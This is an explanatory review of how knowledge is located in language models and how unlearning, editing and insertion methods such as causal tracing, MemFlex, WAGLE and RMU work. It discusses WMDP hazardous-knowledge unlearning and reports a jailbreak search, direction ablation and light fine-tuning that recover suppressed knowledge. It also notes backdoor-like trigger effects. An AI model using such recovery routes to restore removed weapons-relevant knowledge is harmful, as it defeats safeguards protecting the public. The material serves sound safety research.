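# Locating knowledge in language models: what unlearning research contributes to model editing and knowledge insertion

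## What unlearning, model editing and knowledge insertion are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve its predictions. The model picks up facts from the training text rather than having them entered by hand. After training, it can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" without looking it up in a database. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that its weights lead to the right continuation across the ordinary ways of asking.

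Developers sometimes want to change that knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning removes specified knowledge or skills from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Model editing changes a specific fact the model holds, through a targeted change to its weights or to an added memory. Knowledge insertion adds new facts or skills to the parameters, and continual learning does this repeatedly, training on new material in sequence without losing the old. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) motivates unlearning with privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers usually edit a model to correct a mistake or update an outdated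 fact.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds something to them. For one token at layer ℓ, the update is

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

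where a is the contribution of an attention layer and m that of a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running state the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, being simply the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the state unless a later layer cancels it. So there are at least two ways to make a fact disappear from a model's answers: stop the layers from adding it, or let them add it and cancel it further on.

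Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes how strongly each token should draw on the tokens before it, and copies a transformed part of their state to that token. A feed-forward layer works on each token separately. For a model to give the right answer about a person at the last word of a sentence, attention has to carry information to that word from where the person was named.

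Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who proposed reading each such layer as a memory. The layer contains a number of entries, and each entry i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

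Here x is the token's current state, x · k_i measures how well that state matches the key, and f is a function that, in the standard version, turns negative matches into zero. The result, m_i, is how strongly entry i responds. The layer multiplies each value vector by its m_i and adds up the results. A layer usually has four times as many entries as the state vector has numbers (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

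The formula is just the layer's arithmetic written as a sum. Calling it a memory adds the empirical claim that the keys respond to recognizable patterns and the values carry information related to those patterns. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text beginnings that triggered each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as a shared last word, and in the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the next word that a value scored highest matched the actual next word of its key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but in the lower ten layers the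 match was close to zero.

A typical input also activates hundreds of entries in each layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single entry in it, so we should not think of a fact as a single entry that could be deleted. Partly for this reason, there is a second version of the reading, which *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents alongside the original. This version treats the whole pattern of strengths m as one key, which the layer's second weight matrix maps to one value. Editing methods mostly rely on this layer-wide version.

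A team at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls the sports played by 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. In a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the sport, so the model has to combine the two before it can retrieve the answer. Attention in the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1) combines the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a state from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. From around layer 16, a few attention heads carry the sport from the name to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

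The team tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. When they replaced the extraction stage with a fixed linear readout, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also reduced the lookup stage to feed-forward layers 2 to 6 with no attention between them, accuracy was still about 85%, and longer stacks of layers reached 94%. They had kept only athletes whose sport the model already gave with more than 50% confidence, so the figures describe facts the model recalls reliably. The sport was still fairly easy to read from the state when the model received only the name, so the lookup happens whether or not the prompt asks about sport.

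The same pattern holds for a wider range of facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 and GPT-J and blocked attention from the last token to selected earlier ones. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation asked about, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. They also found that the attention heads that extract the answer often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which makes it harder to treat the feed-forward layers as the only place where facts are stored.

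### What the changed model should do

It helps to define unlearning, model editing and knowledge insertion by behaviour before asking which weights they change. Let f be the original model and f′ the changed one. The target scope is the set of inputs whose answers should change, which should include rephrasings of the same question. Li and colleagues state the conditions for unlearning and editing this way, and insertion fits the same form.

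| Operation | Inside the target scope | Outside the target scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | f′(x) ≠ y, where y is the answer to be forgotten | f′(x) = f(x) |
| Editing | f′(x) = y\*, where y\* replaces the old answer y | f′(x) = f(x) |
| Insertion | f′(x) = y\*, where f had no right answer to replace | f′(x) = f(x) |

The right-hand column is the same throughout, and it accounts for much of the difficulty in practice. Training a network on anything tends to disturb what it learned earlier, and researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Unlearning methods have to avoid it just as much as continual learning methods do.

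Unlearning differs from the other two in the middle column because its condition specifies an answer to avoid but no answer to give. A model meets it by replying to a question about Michael Jordan with "golf", random characters or "I don't know". Li and colleagues choose "I don't know", since a model that had never seen the data should respond that way. This choice makes unlearning an edit whose new answer is "I don't know". They also give a stricter ideal, under which the changed model should approximate one retrained from scratch on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. Retraining a large model this way is too expensive to be a routine check.

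All of this is easiest to apply to facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle), which can be tested with a handful of questions. Its rank-one editing method takes such a triple as input and writes a new key and value into a single layer. A skill has no such form. Finding vulnerabilities in software, for example, means giving suitable answers to an unlimited range of problems, many of which nobody has written down, so neither y nor the edge of the target scope is well defined. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish removing data from controlling capabilities, and they are much more hopeful about removing data. A model that has lost a chemical synthesis route may work it out again from ordinary chemistry that it was supposed to keep. Most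 experiments on where networks store knowledge use athletes, landmarks or invented authors, and their results may not carry over to skills.

### Removal, suppression and how to tell them apart

The conditions in the table concern only outputs. One model might meet the unlearning condition because its layers no longer compute Michael Jordan's sport, which is removal. Another might still compute the sport but fail to pass it on. This is suppression, which stops knowledge from being expressed but leaves it in the weights. Barez and colleagues define unlearning as requiring a system that neither exhibits nor retains the forgotten material, which is removal, but a few lines later they describe the aim as suppression or removal. The looser wording may be closer to what current methods achieve. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report earlier findings that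 these methods alter how a model retrieves knowledge rather than the value vectors that hold it.

Edits raise the same doubt. Benz and colleagues successfully edited GPT-2 XL to answer that Elon Musk was born in Germany. In the unedited model, words connected with South Africa first became prominent at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact where it was stored, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that an edited model can give the intended answer through an unnatural mechanism that the output doesn't reveal.

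To test an unlearned model, researchers divide their examples into a forget set, which covers the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Lee and colleagues use 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with a tenth in the forget set and the rest in the retain set. Both sets are needed because a method can fail on either one. Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, to 40 real-world facts in Llama 2 7B. The overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell to zero on both sets because the method had severely damaged the model. With one editing method, on a different dataset, the overlap stayed at 1.00, the maximum, on both sets, so the model had forgotten nothing.

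A retain set drawn from the same kind of question can still miss side effects elsewhere, so Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also test their edited models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. They also check whether the change generalizes to other forms of the question. Their training prompt asks the model to complete a sentence about an athlete, and the test asks for the athlete's sport in multiple-choice format, with worked examples. A method that only teaches the model to avoid one word after one phrase will fail this test.

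Rephrasing a question tests only what a user can reach by asking. In the relearning test, which goes further, researchers train the unlearned model again and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Guo and colleagues retrain on half of the edited facts and test the other half. The split is important because recovery on the retrained half might just be new learning. If the model also regains the sports of athletes who were absent from the retraining, the information was probably still in the weights, because a name gives little clue to a sport. This inference is weaker when every athlete in the forget set plays the same sport, as in some of their experiments, since the model could learn one answer and apply it to all. It is weaker still for skills, because practice on some problems should help with others even if the model never had the skill, so a fair comparison needs such a model. Subject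 to these cautions, unlearning has a poor record on relearning tests. Barez and colleagues cite half a dozen studies in which a small amount of further training brought back knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed.

### Whether removing knowledge teaches how to write it

Reliably removing a fact from a network, rather than just stopping the network from stating it, seems to require knowing which weights produce it, and inserting a fact seems to require much the same understanding. Research points to three different answers on whether learning to find and remove knowledge also teaches how to insert it.

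One view, which Li and colleagues support, is that removing knowledge and writing it are the same operation with different target answers, so a tool for one also works for the other. A second view is that the weights holding a piece of knowledge are not necessarily the ones to change. This view draws on experiments in which Lee and colleagues set the storage location themselves. The third view is that developers should give knowledge a fixed place during training rather than start by searching a finished model. One way to do this is gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parameters.

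## How facts and skills are located in a trained network

Most methods for locating knowledge have the same basic form, which Guo and colleagues write down explicitly. Researchers divide the network into components, compute a score S(c) for how much each component c matters to a fact, and keep the components whose scores exceed a threshold τ:

$$C_\tau = \{c : |S(c)| > \tau\}$$

A component can be as large as a layer or as small as a single weight. Researchers choose the score threshold for selecting components, and Guo and colleagues set it so that the main methods they compare all return the same number of parameters. This makes the comparison fair, but the procedure then returns a location whether or not the fact has one. If a fact were spread evenly over the network, small differences in score would still rank some components above others.

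### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. The idea is to spoil the model's answer by corrupting the subject of the prompt, then put back one internal state at a time and see which states bring the answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure has three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record the state of every token after every layer, along with the probability of "Seattle".
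2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. This hides much of the information about which building the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In a restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the state of one token at one layer with its value from the clean run. The computation then continues without further interference.

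The score of a state h is its indirect effect, where o is the right answer:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect of that state is 0.30, out of a total effect of 0.55.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect in the middle layers, several words before the answer, was the new finding. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from them.

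Restoring the state at layer 15 also restores what every earlier layer contributed, so a large effect there doesn't mean that layer 15 supplied the fact. To separate the contributions, Meng and colleagues restored only what the feed-forward layers had added at the subject's last token. The effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored an early state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. So it seems that the middle feed-forward layers must process the early information about the subject before it can produce the answer. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not produce this pattern.

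A trace may locate where the model identifies the subject rather than where it stores the fact. The corruption hides which building the prompt is about, so restoring a state could repair the answer just by identifying the building again, with the fact itself coming from later weights. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied causal tracing to a model that takes spoken prompts. They located the subject in the recording, added noise to that stretch only, and restored nine neighbouring layers at a time. On one of their two datasets, the strongest effects within the audio encoder, which processes sound before passing it to the language model, came at around layers 25 to 31. Chung and colleagues conclude that facts are stored jointly in the encoder and the language model. But the encoder would also show strong effects if it only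 recognized the spoken name.

A causal trace identifies a token position and a layer, or a band of layers. Averages over many facts are more dependable than the result for a single fact. Benz and colleagues, whose 2026 tool includes causal tracing, traced three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 12, 16 and 20 of GPT-2 XL. Two phrasings about the Space Needle gave layers 14 and 18. These are a few hand-picked cases, and the layers are in roughly the same region, but the results suggest that a trace can't reliably single out one layer. The choice of corruption may also matter. Meng and colleagues report that their results held up under different kinds of noise, whereas Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that changing the corruption or the measure of success can move the apparent location.

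Causal tracing requires no training, but it does require many runs of the model. Tracing every state for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 480 restored runs, or 1,440 if the researcher also traces attention and feed-forward contributions separately. The number of runs grows with prompt length and model depth, and it grows much faster if the researcher tests individual neurons.

### Attribution patching and neuron scores

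Attribution patching, which Guo and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda (2023), estimates all these effects at once. It relies on the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each number inside the network changes. If the probability of the answer responded to a state in a straight line, the indirect effect would simply be the size of the change times the slope:

$$\text{IE}(h) \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_h P(o)$$

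Here the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Training software computes gradients for every state in one backward pass through the network, so the whole map takes a clean run, a corrupted run and a backward pass. The backward pass replaces the 480 restored runs in the example above, and mapping neurons instead of layers takes little more computation.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate because it uses a linear estimate, and networks don't respond linearly. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, and restoring a state adds 6 to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the scores of all other words stay the same, the true probability rises to about 80%. The linear estimate predicts only about 7%, because the slope at 1% is very shallow. Measuring the effect on the logit avoids this error, but other nonlinearities in the network remain.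 Guo and colleagues consider attribution patching acceptably accurate for their purposes. A cautious researcher could use it to shortlist components and then check them with real restored runs.

Another remedy is to compute the slope at several points. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, use this approach to find individual neurons, the entries of the feed-forward memory. For each neuron and each forget-set example, they scale the neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value β in m equal steps. At each step they take the gradient of the loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answer, and average the results:

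$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\Big|_{a = j\beta/m}$$

With enough steps, this approaches the difference in loss between the neuron at normal strength and the neuron switched off. The technique comes from work on "knowledge neurons" by Dai and colleagues (2022), so it's about as old as causal tracing. Its compute requirement falls between those of the two methods above. It takes m gradient computations where attribution patching takes one, and many times more if the researcher scales each neuron separately.

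Agarwal and colleagues sum each neuron's scores over the forget set and call a neuron critical if its total exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest total in its layer. Because the cutoff is relative to each layer's maximum, even a layer that has little to do with the forget set will usually have some critical neurons. They report that the signal was concentrated in fewer neurons in Llama 2 7B than in the smaller OLMo 1B. How localized a piece of knowledge looks may therefore depend on the model as well as the knowledge.

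### Probes and path patching

All the scores so far measure effects on the model's output. Guo and colleagues call such methods output tracing and worry that they favour the wrong stage of recall. The components that extract and format an answer affect the output directly, but many facts share them. The layers that look the fact up are more spread out and affect the output only through later stages. Guo and colleagues therefore search for the lookup stage by examining the model's intermediate computations.

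A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal state. Using Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, researchers repeated part of the Google DeepMind study of athletes. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict an athlete's sport from the state at that layer, then identified the layers over which accuracy rose steeply. The rise is more informative than the peak, because probes at later layers can still predict the sport even if those layers contribute nothing.

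Probes take little compute, but they need many examples with answers in a few categories. They work well when the possible answers are three sports, but a collection of facts about birthplaces, languages and employers has too many possible answers. A probe also shows only that information is present, and that information may have little to do with how the model recalls the fact. Benz and colleagues give an example, although they read candidate words directly from the state instead of training a probe. For prompts containing the phrase "in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten leading candidates at layer 2 or 3. When they reworded the prompt so that "downtown" no longer came right before the answer, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early. They think the model was probably just matching "downtown" with "Seattle".

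For CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts that Meng and colleagues compiled, Guo and colleagues used path patching instead. Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything that comes after it. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. This makes it possible to follow a fact backwards from the answer in two steps:

1. The researchers patch the direct path from each attention head and feed-forward layer to the model's final output. They measure the change in the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Components with a large direct effect form the extraction mechanism.
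2. They patch the paths from the feed-forward layers to the extraction mechanism. The feed-forward layers that contribute most through this route are the lookup layers.

For a prompt about the Space Needle, the search might first find an attention head that copies "Seattle" to the end of the prompt. It would then find the feed-forward layers that made "Seattle" available at the word "Needle" for the head to copy. A method that ranked components only by their direct effect on the answer would find the head but could miss those layers.

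Working backwards also reduces the computation needed. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,056 heads and feed-forward layers, and over half a million pairs in which one component can feed into another. The two-step search needs only about a thousand patches per prompt. However, a person has to decide what counts as the extraction mechanism, and Guo and colleagues describe their localizations as manually derived.

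On GPT-2 XL, causal tracing pointed to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, where we would expect a lookup to happen. Path patching goes further by separating the lookup layers from the components that depend on them, whereas causal tracing's map of indirect effects shows both as important. Path patching and attribution patching date from 2023, and researchers are still comparing related methods, for example in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025).

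### Scoring parameters by their gradients

Causal tracing identifies a hidden state, but not which weights to change to remove a fact. It also has trouble distinguishing two facts about the same subject. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) consider a model that should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still name her best-known book. Causal tracing would corrupt her name, which would spoil both answers, so the two traces might well look alike. Their method, MemFlex, compares the forget set and the retain set by computing how each would change the model's parameters.

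The method begins by replacing the right answer to each forget-set question with a random one and computing the gradient of the loss. The replacement may look odd, but it has a mathematical advantage. If p is the model's list of probabilities for the next word and e_y is a list with 1 for the target word y and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is

$$p - e_y$$

When the model already gives the right answer with near certainty, p and e_y are almost equal and the gradient almost vanishes. Tian and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the facts to be forgotten until the models reproduced them perfectly, so the right answers would have given hardly any signal. Substituting a random target gives a large gradient, which pushes the model away from the right answer and towards an arbitrary word. They average the gradients from five different random substitutions,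 so the pushes towards arbitrary words partly cancel out while the push away from the right answer remains.

They do the same with the retain set. Each module then has a forget gradient G_f and a retain gradient G_r. A module here means one of the small matrices added by LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains such matrices alongside the original weights. MemFlex selects a module if it meets two conditions:

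$$\cos(G_f, G_r) < \mu \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert G_f \rVert > \sigma$$

The cosine between the forget and retain gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A module therefore needs a forget gradient that is large enough and differs enough in direction from the retain gradient.

The table shows three modules with invented numbers, using cutoffs of μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

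| Module | Size of forget gradient | Cosine with retain gradient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.9 | Rejected: direction too similar |
| B | 3.0 | 0.1 | Selected |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | Rejected: forget gradient too small |

Ranking modules by the size of the forget gradient alone would put A first, even though changes that disrupt the forget set there also disrupt the retain set. Suppose the retain gradient has size 2.0 in both A and B, and we update each module with one gradient descent step on the forget set's random answers, using a small learning rate η. In A, the loss on random answers falls by about 25η on the forget set (5.0 × 5.0) and by 9η on the retain set (5.0 × 2.0 × 0.9). In B, it falls by 9η and 0.6η. A larger fall means more damage to the right answers, so for the same amount of forgetting, A does more than five times as much damage to retained knowledge as B.

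Where MemFlex locates knowledge depends heavily on two cutoffs, μ and σ, that the researcher picks. When Lee and colleagues adapted the method to score value vectors instead of LoRA modules, they set μ to 0.95 and chose σ so that about 10% of the vectors passed. At that value of μ, module A would have been selected too, although cosines for different kinds of component aren't strictly comparable.

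The search also covers only the components that the researcher includes. Tian and colleagues put invented personal data into the model by training LoRA modules, so it made sense to look for the data there. But they note that the original weights also held some of the knowledge about the copyrighted books in their other dataset. The search could not have found that knowledge because it covered only the added modules.

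To find which parameters to update, MemFlex computes five gradients for each example in the forget set and, by the same procedure, five for each example in the retain set. The unlearning steps that follow are slightly faster because they update fewer parameters. With Llama 2 7B, each step took 3.0 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the fastest of the other methods whose times Tian and colleagues report. These times don't include the initial search for parameters.

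*WAGLE* (2024) goes down to individual weights. As Lee and colleagues restate it, the score of weight j is

$$S_j = \theta_j\, g^f_j - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_j\, g^f_j$$

where θ_j is the weight's current value and g^f_j and g^r_j are its forget and retain gradients. The product θ_j g^f_j estimates how strongly the forget loss would respond if someone set the weight to zero. The score then goes down if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign, as a penalty for likely interference with retained knowledge. The scaling factor γ comes from the average curvature of the retain loss. MemFlex rejects a module outright once the directions are too similar, whereas in *WAGLE* a large enough effect on the forget set can outweigh the penalty.

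*WAGLE* compares its method with much simpler ways of choosing weights, such as taking the largest or a random selection. These are useful controls because neither uses the forget set. The share of weights selected also matters. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the original procedure, they updated the top 80% of weights. Leaving the other 20% unchanged may still protect some retained knowledge, but selecting so much of the network tells us little about where a fact is.

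Scoring value vectors doesn't require gradients. Activations, a method Lee and colleagues take from Chang and colleagues (2024), multiplies the strength of each memory entry's response by the length of its value vector and averages the result over the answer's tokens. It needs only a forward pass, but it measures how active an entry is on the forget set without checking whether retained facts use the same entry. Lee and colleagues (2025) used MemFlex, WAGLE and Activations as baselines, but their results cast doubt on whether any of the three selects better weights than chance.

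### What "localized" can mean

When researchers say that a fact is localized in a component, they may mean that the component is sufficient for the correct answer, necessary for it, or the place where the fact is stored. A component is sufficient if repairing it restores the correct answer while the rest of the computation stays damaged. It is necessary if the model loses the correct answer when the component is disabled and the rest works normally. The fact is stored in the weights that came to hold it when the model learned it.

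Redundancy is one reason why restoration tests and removal tests can disagree about which layers matter for a fact. Suppose two layers each add 4 points to the score of "Seattle", and "Seattle" needs 3 points to beat the other candidates. Restoring either layer brings back the answer, so a restoration test identifies both. Disabling either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies 4 points, so a removal test identifies neither. If the layers stored the same information but "Seattle" needed 6 points, both layers would be necessary and neither would be sufficient, so the test results would be reversed.

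Trained networks can contain redundant components. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how a small GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They identified 26 attention heads that carry out the task. Some were backups that took over when the researchers disabled the heads that normally supply the name. Because the backups compensate, disabling those heads one at a time would understate how much each contributes.

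A component can also be necessary for recalling facts without storing any. For example, if an attention head copies information about a landmark's city from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt, disabling that head may stop the model from recalling the locations of hundreds of landmarks. The head might only pass those facts on, although some extraction heads do store such facts themselves.

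The methods described above therefore support different claims:

| Method | What it returns | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Token position and layer | The state there is enough to recover part of the answer |
| Attribution patching | States, heads, layers or neurons | The same, as a linear estimate |
| Probes | Layers | The attribute becomes readable there |
| Path patching | Components and the connections between them | The answer depends on that connection |
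| Stepwise neuron scores | Neurons | Switching the neuron off would change the loss |
| MemFlex and *WAGLE* | Modules or weights | A change there would affect the forget set, with limited effect on the retain set |

None of the entries in the right-hand column establishes that the component stores the fact. The last row is the most relevant to unlearning and editing, but a good place to make a change may not be where the old fact is stored. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. If that's right, writing "Paris" into a layer shows that the layer can hold the Space Needle's location, but doesn't show where "Seattle" was stored. Researchers can be confident about where something is stored when they have controlled it themselves, as Lee and colleagues did by letting the forget set update only a chosen tenth of the value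 vectors.

Whether a fact looks localized also depends on the units of analysis. The same fact can be distributed over thousands of neurons but concentrated in a few units of another kind, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations.

Skills are harder to locate than facts in any of these senses. Causal tracing needs a subject to corrupt and a single right continuation, and the probes described above need answers that fall into a few classes. Finding software vulnerabilities meets neither requirement. Gradient scores need only examples and a loss, so researchers can compute them for skills as well as facts. But the scores identify the weights that matter for those particular examples, and other examples of the same skill might select different ones. Researchers can check for this by scoring two halves of the example set separately and measuring how much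 the selected weights overlap. A small overlap means that the scores are specific to the examples used.

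## How located knowledge is disrupted

After locating knowledge in a model, researchers still need an operation that disrupts that knowledge. Some operations don't use the location, and may act on the model's activations, its output probabilities or features extracted from the activations. Researchers who want to insert knowledge may be able to reuse parts of these methods, such as a loss that would accept a different target or a way to protect everything else the model knows.

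### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model to produce useless activations when it reads about an unwanted topic. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method. They choose a layer ℓ, draw a random vector u of length 1 and keep it fixed throughout training. If h_t is the original model's state after layer ℓ at token t, and h′_t is the state in the model under training, the forget loss is

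$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t} \lVert h'_t - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

where D_f is the forget set, |x| is the number of tokens in the text x, and c sets the length of the target vector. Training therefore pulls the state towards the same point at every token of every forget-set text. The retain loss keeps the states on other text, D_r, close to where they were, and the full loss adds the two with a weight α:

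$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t} \lVert h'_t - h_t \rVert^2\right], \qquad L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Li, Pan and colleagues found it sufficient to update layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory. They say this works because later layers have difficulty processing unusually long activation vectors from an early layer. The procedure does not include a search for where the knowledge is stored. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou (2026) criticize this and point out that researchers choose the layer by its results.

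RMU's target vector, c·u, doesn't represent an answer. The entries of u are random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to give the vector length 1. Because they are all positive, two independent draws of u would have a cosine of about 0.75, so the directions vary less than "random" suggests. Writing facts would require replacing c·u with a different meaningful vector for each fact, and RMU doesn't include a way to find those vectors. It does provide a training set-up that moves chosen states towards a chosen point while holding other states still.

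Li, Pan and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to test such methods. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version of *The WMDP Benchmark* published at a conference later in 2024 had 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a precursor to it, because a public list of the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

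They trained on biology papers and on documents from GitHub, without using the questions themselves. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the cost to the model's general abilities. The results for three open models from 2023, in percent correct, were as follows:

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
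|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. SCRUB, the best of three alternatives on Zephyr's biology questions, only reduced the score to 43.8%, and it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. RMU's overall losses on MMLU were small, but it also removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected retain sets from biology and computing, but general Wikipedia text worked better because training the model to retain closely related material risked teaching it what they had just removed.

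Their own checks suggested the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the unlearned models did little better than chance, and an automated search for a jailbreak prompt produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. The same search had succeeded on the original Yi 34B in fewer than 50 steps. The jailbreak experiment used only one question from each of the two subjects.

Later work suggests that RMU suppresses knowledge. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai found in 2024 that projecting a single direction out of an RMU model's activations recovers a significant fraction of the knowledge. They suggested that the model detects hazardous prompts and then adds a large vector that overwrites its state. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) discusses this finding and also reports that Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions after RMU, compared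 with 25% before. A model that lacks the knowledge can also favour one option, but such a strong shift fits the idea that RMU disrupts the model's processing. The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also reports higher biology scores after a direction was ablated in models treated with RMU or with one of the output-based methods below.

If the model does detect the topic and inject noise, we would expect false alarms. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports such cases, in which a single token from the forget set in an otherwise ordinary question can make the model misbehave, much as a trigger phrase does in a model with a planted backdoor. Such a detector is half of what a written fact needs, since the fact's key has to respond to its subject, but RMU's detector responds to a whole domain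 and leads only to noise.

How RMU compares with newer methods depends on the test. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention throughout unlearning, using their questions about fictitious authors. RMU scored about 0.51 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.44 on OLMo 2 7B (higher is better), while negative preference optimization, explained below, scored about 0.63 and 0.64. They allowed each method to change only a tenth of the value vectors, which isn't how RMU normally works. When they compared forgetting at a fixed level of general ability, RMU did slightly better than negative preference optimization on OLMo.

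Tian and Zhou got a different ranking on Zephyr and hazardous biology. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on 500 samples of unrelated Wikipedia text and then tested them on biology questions, of which the original model got 35.4% wrong. The RMU model still got 68.5% wrong, but the model treated with preference optimization got only 39.8% wrong, so it had recovered most of its knowledge.

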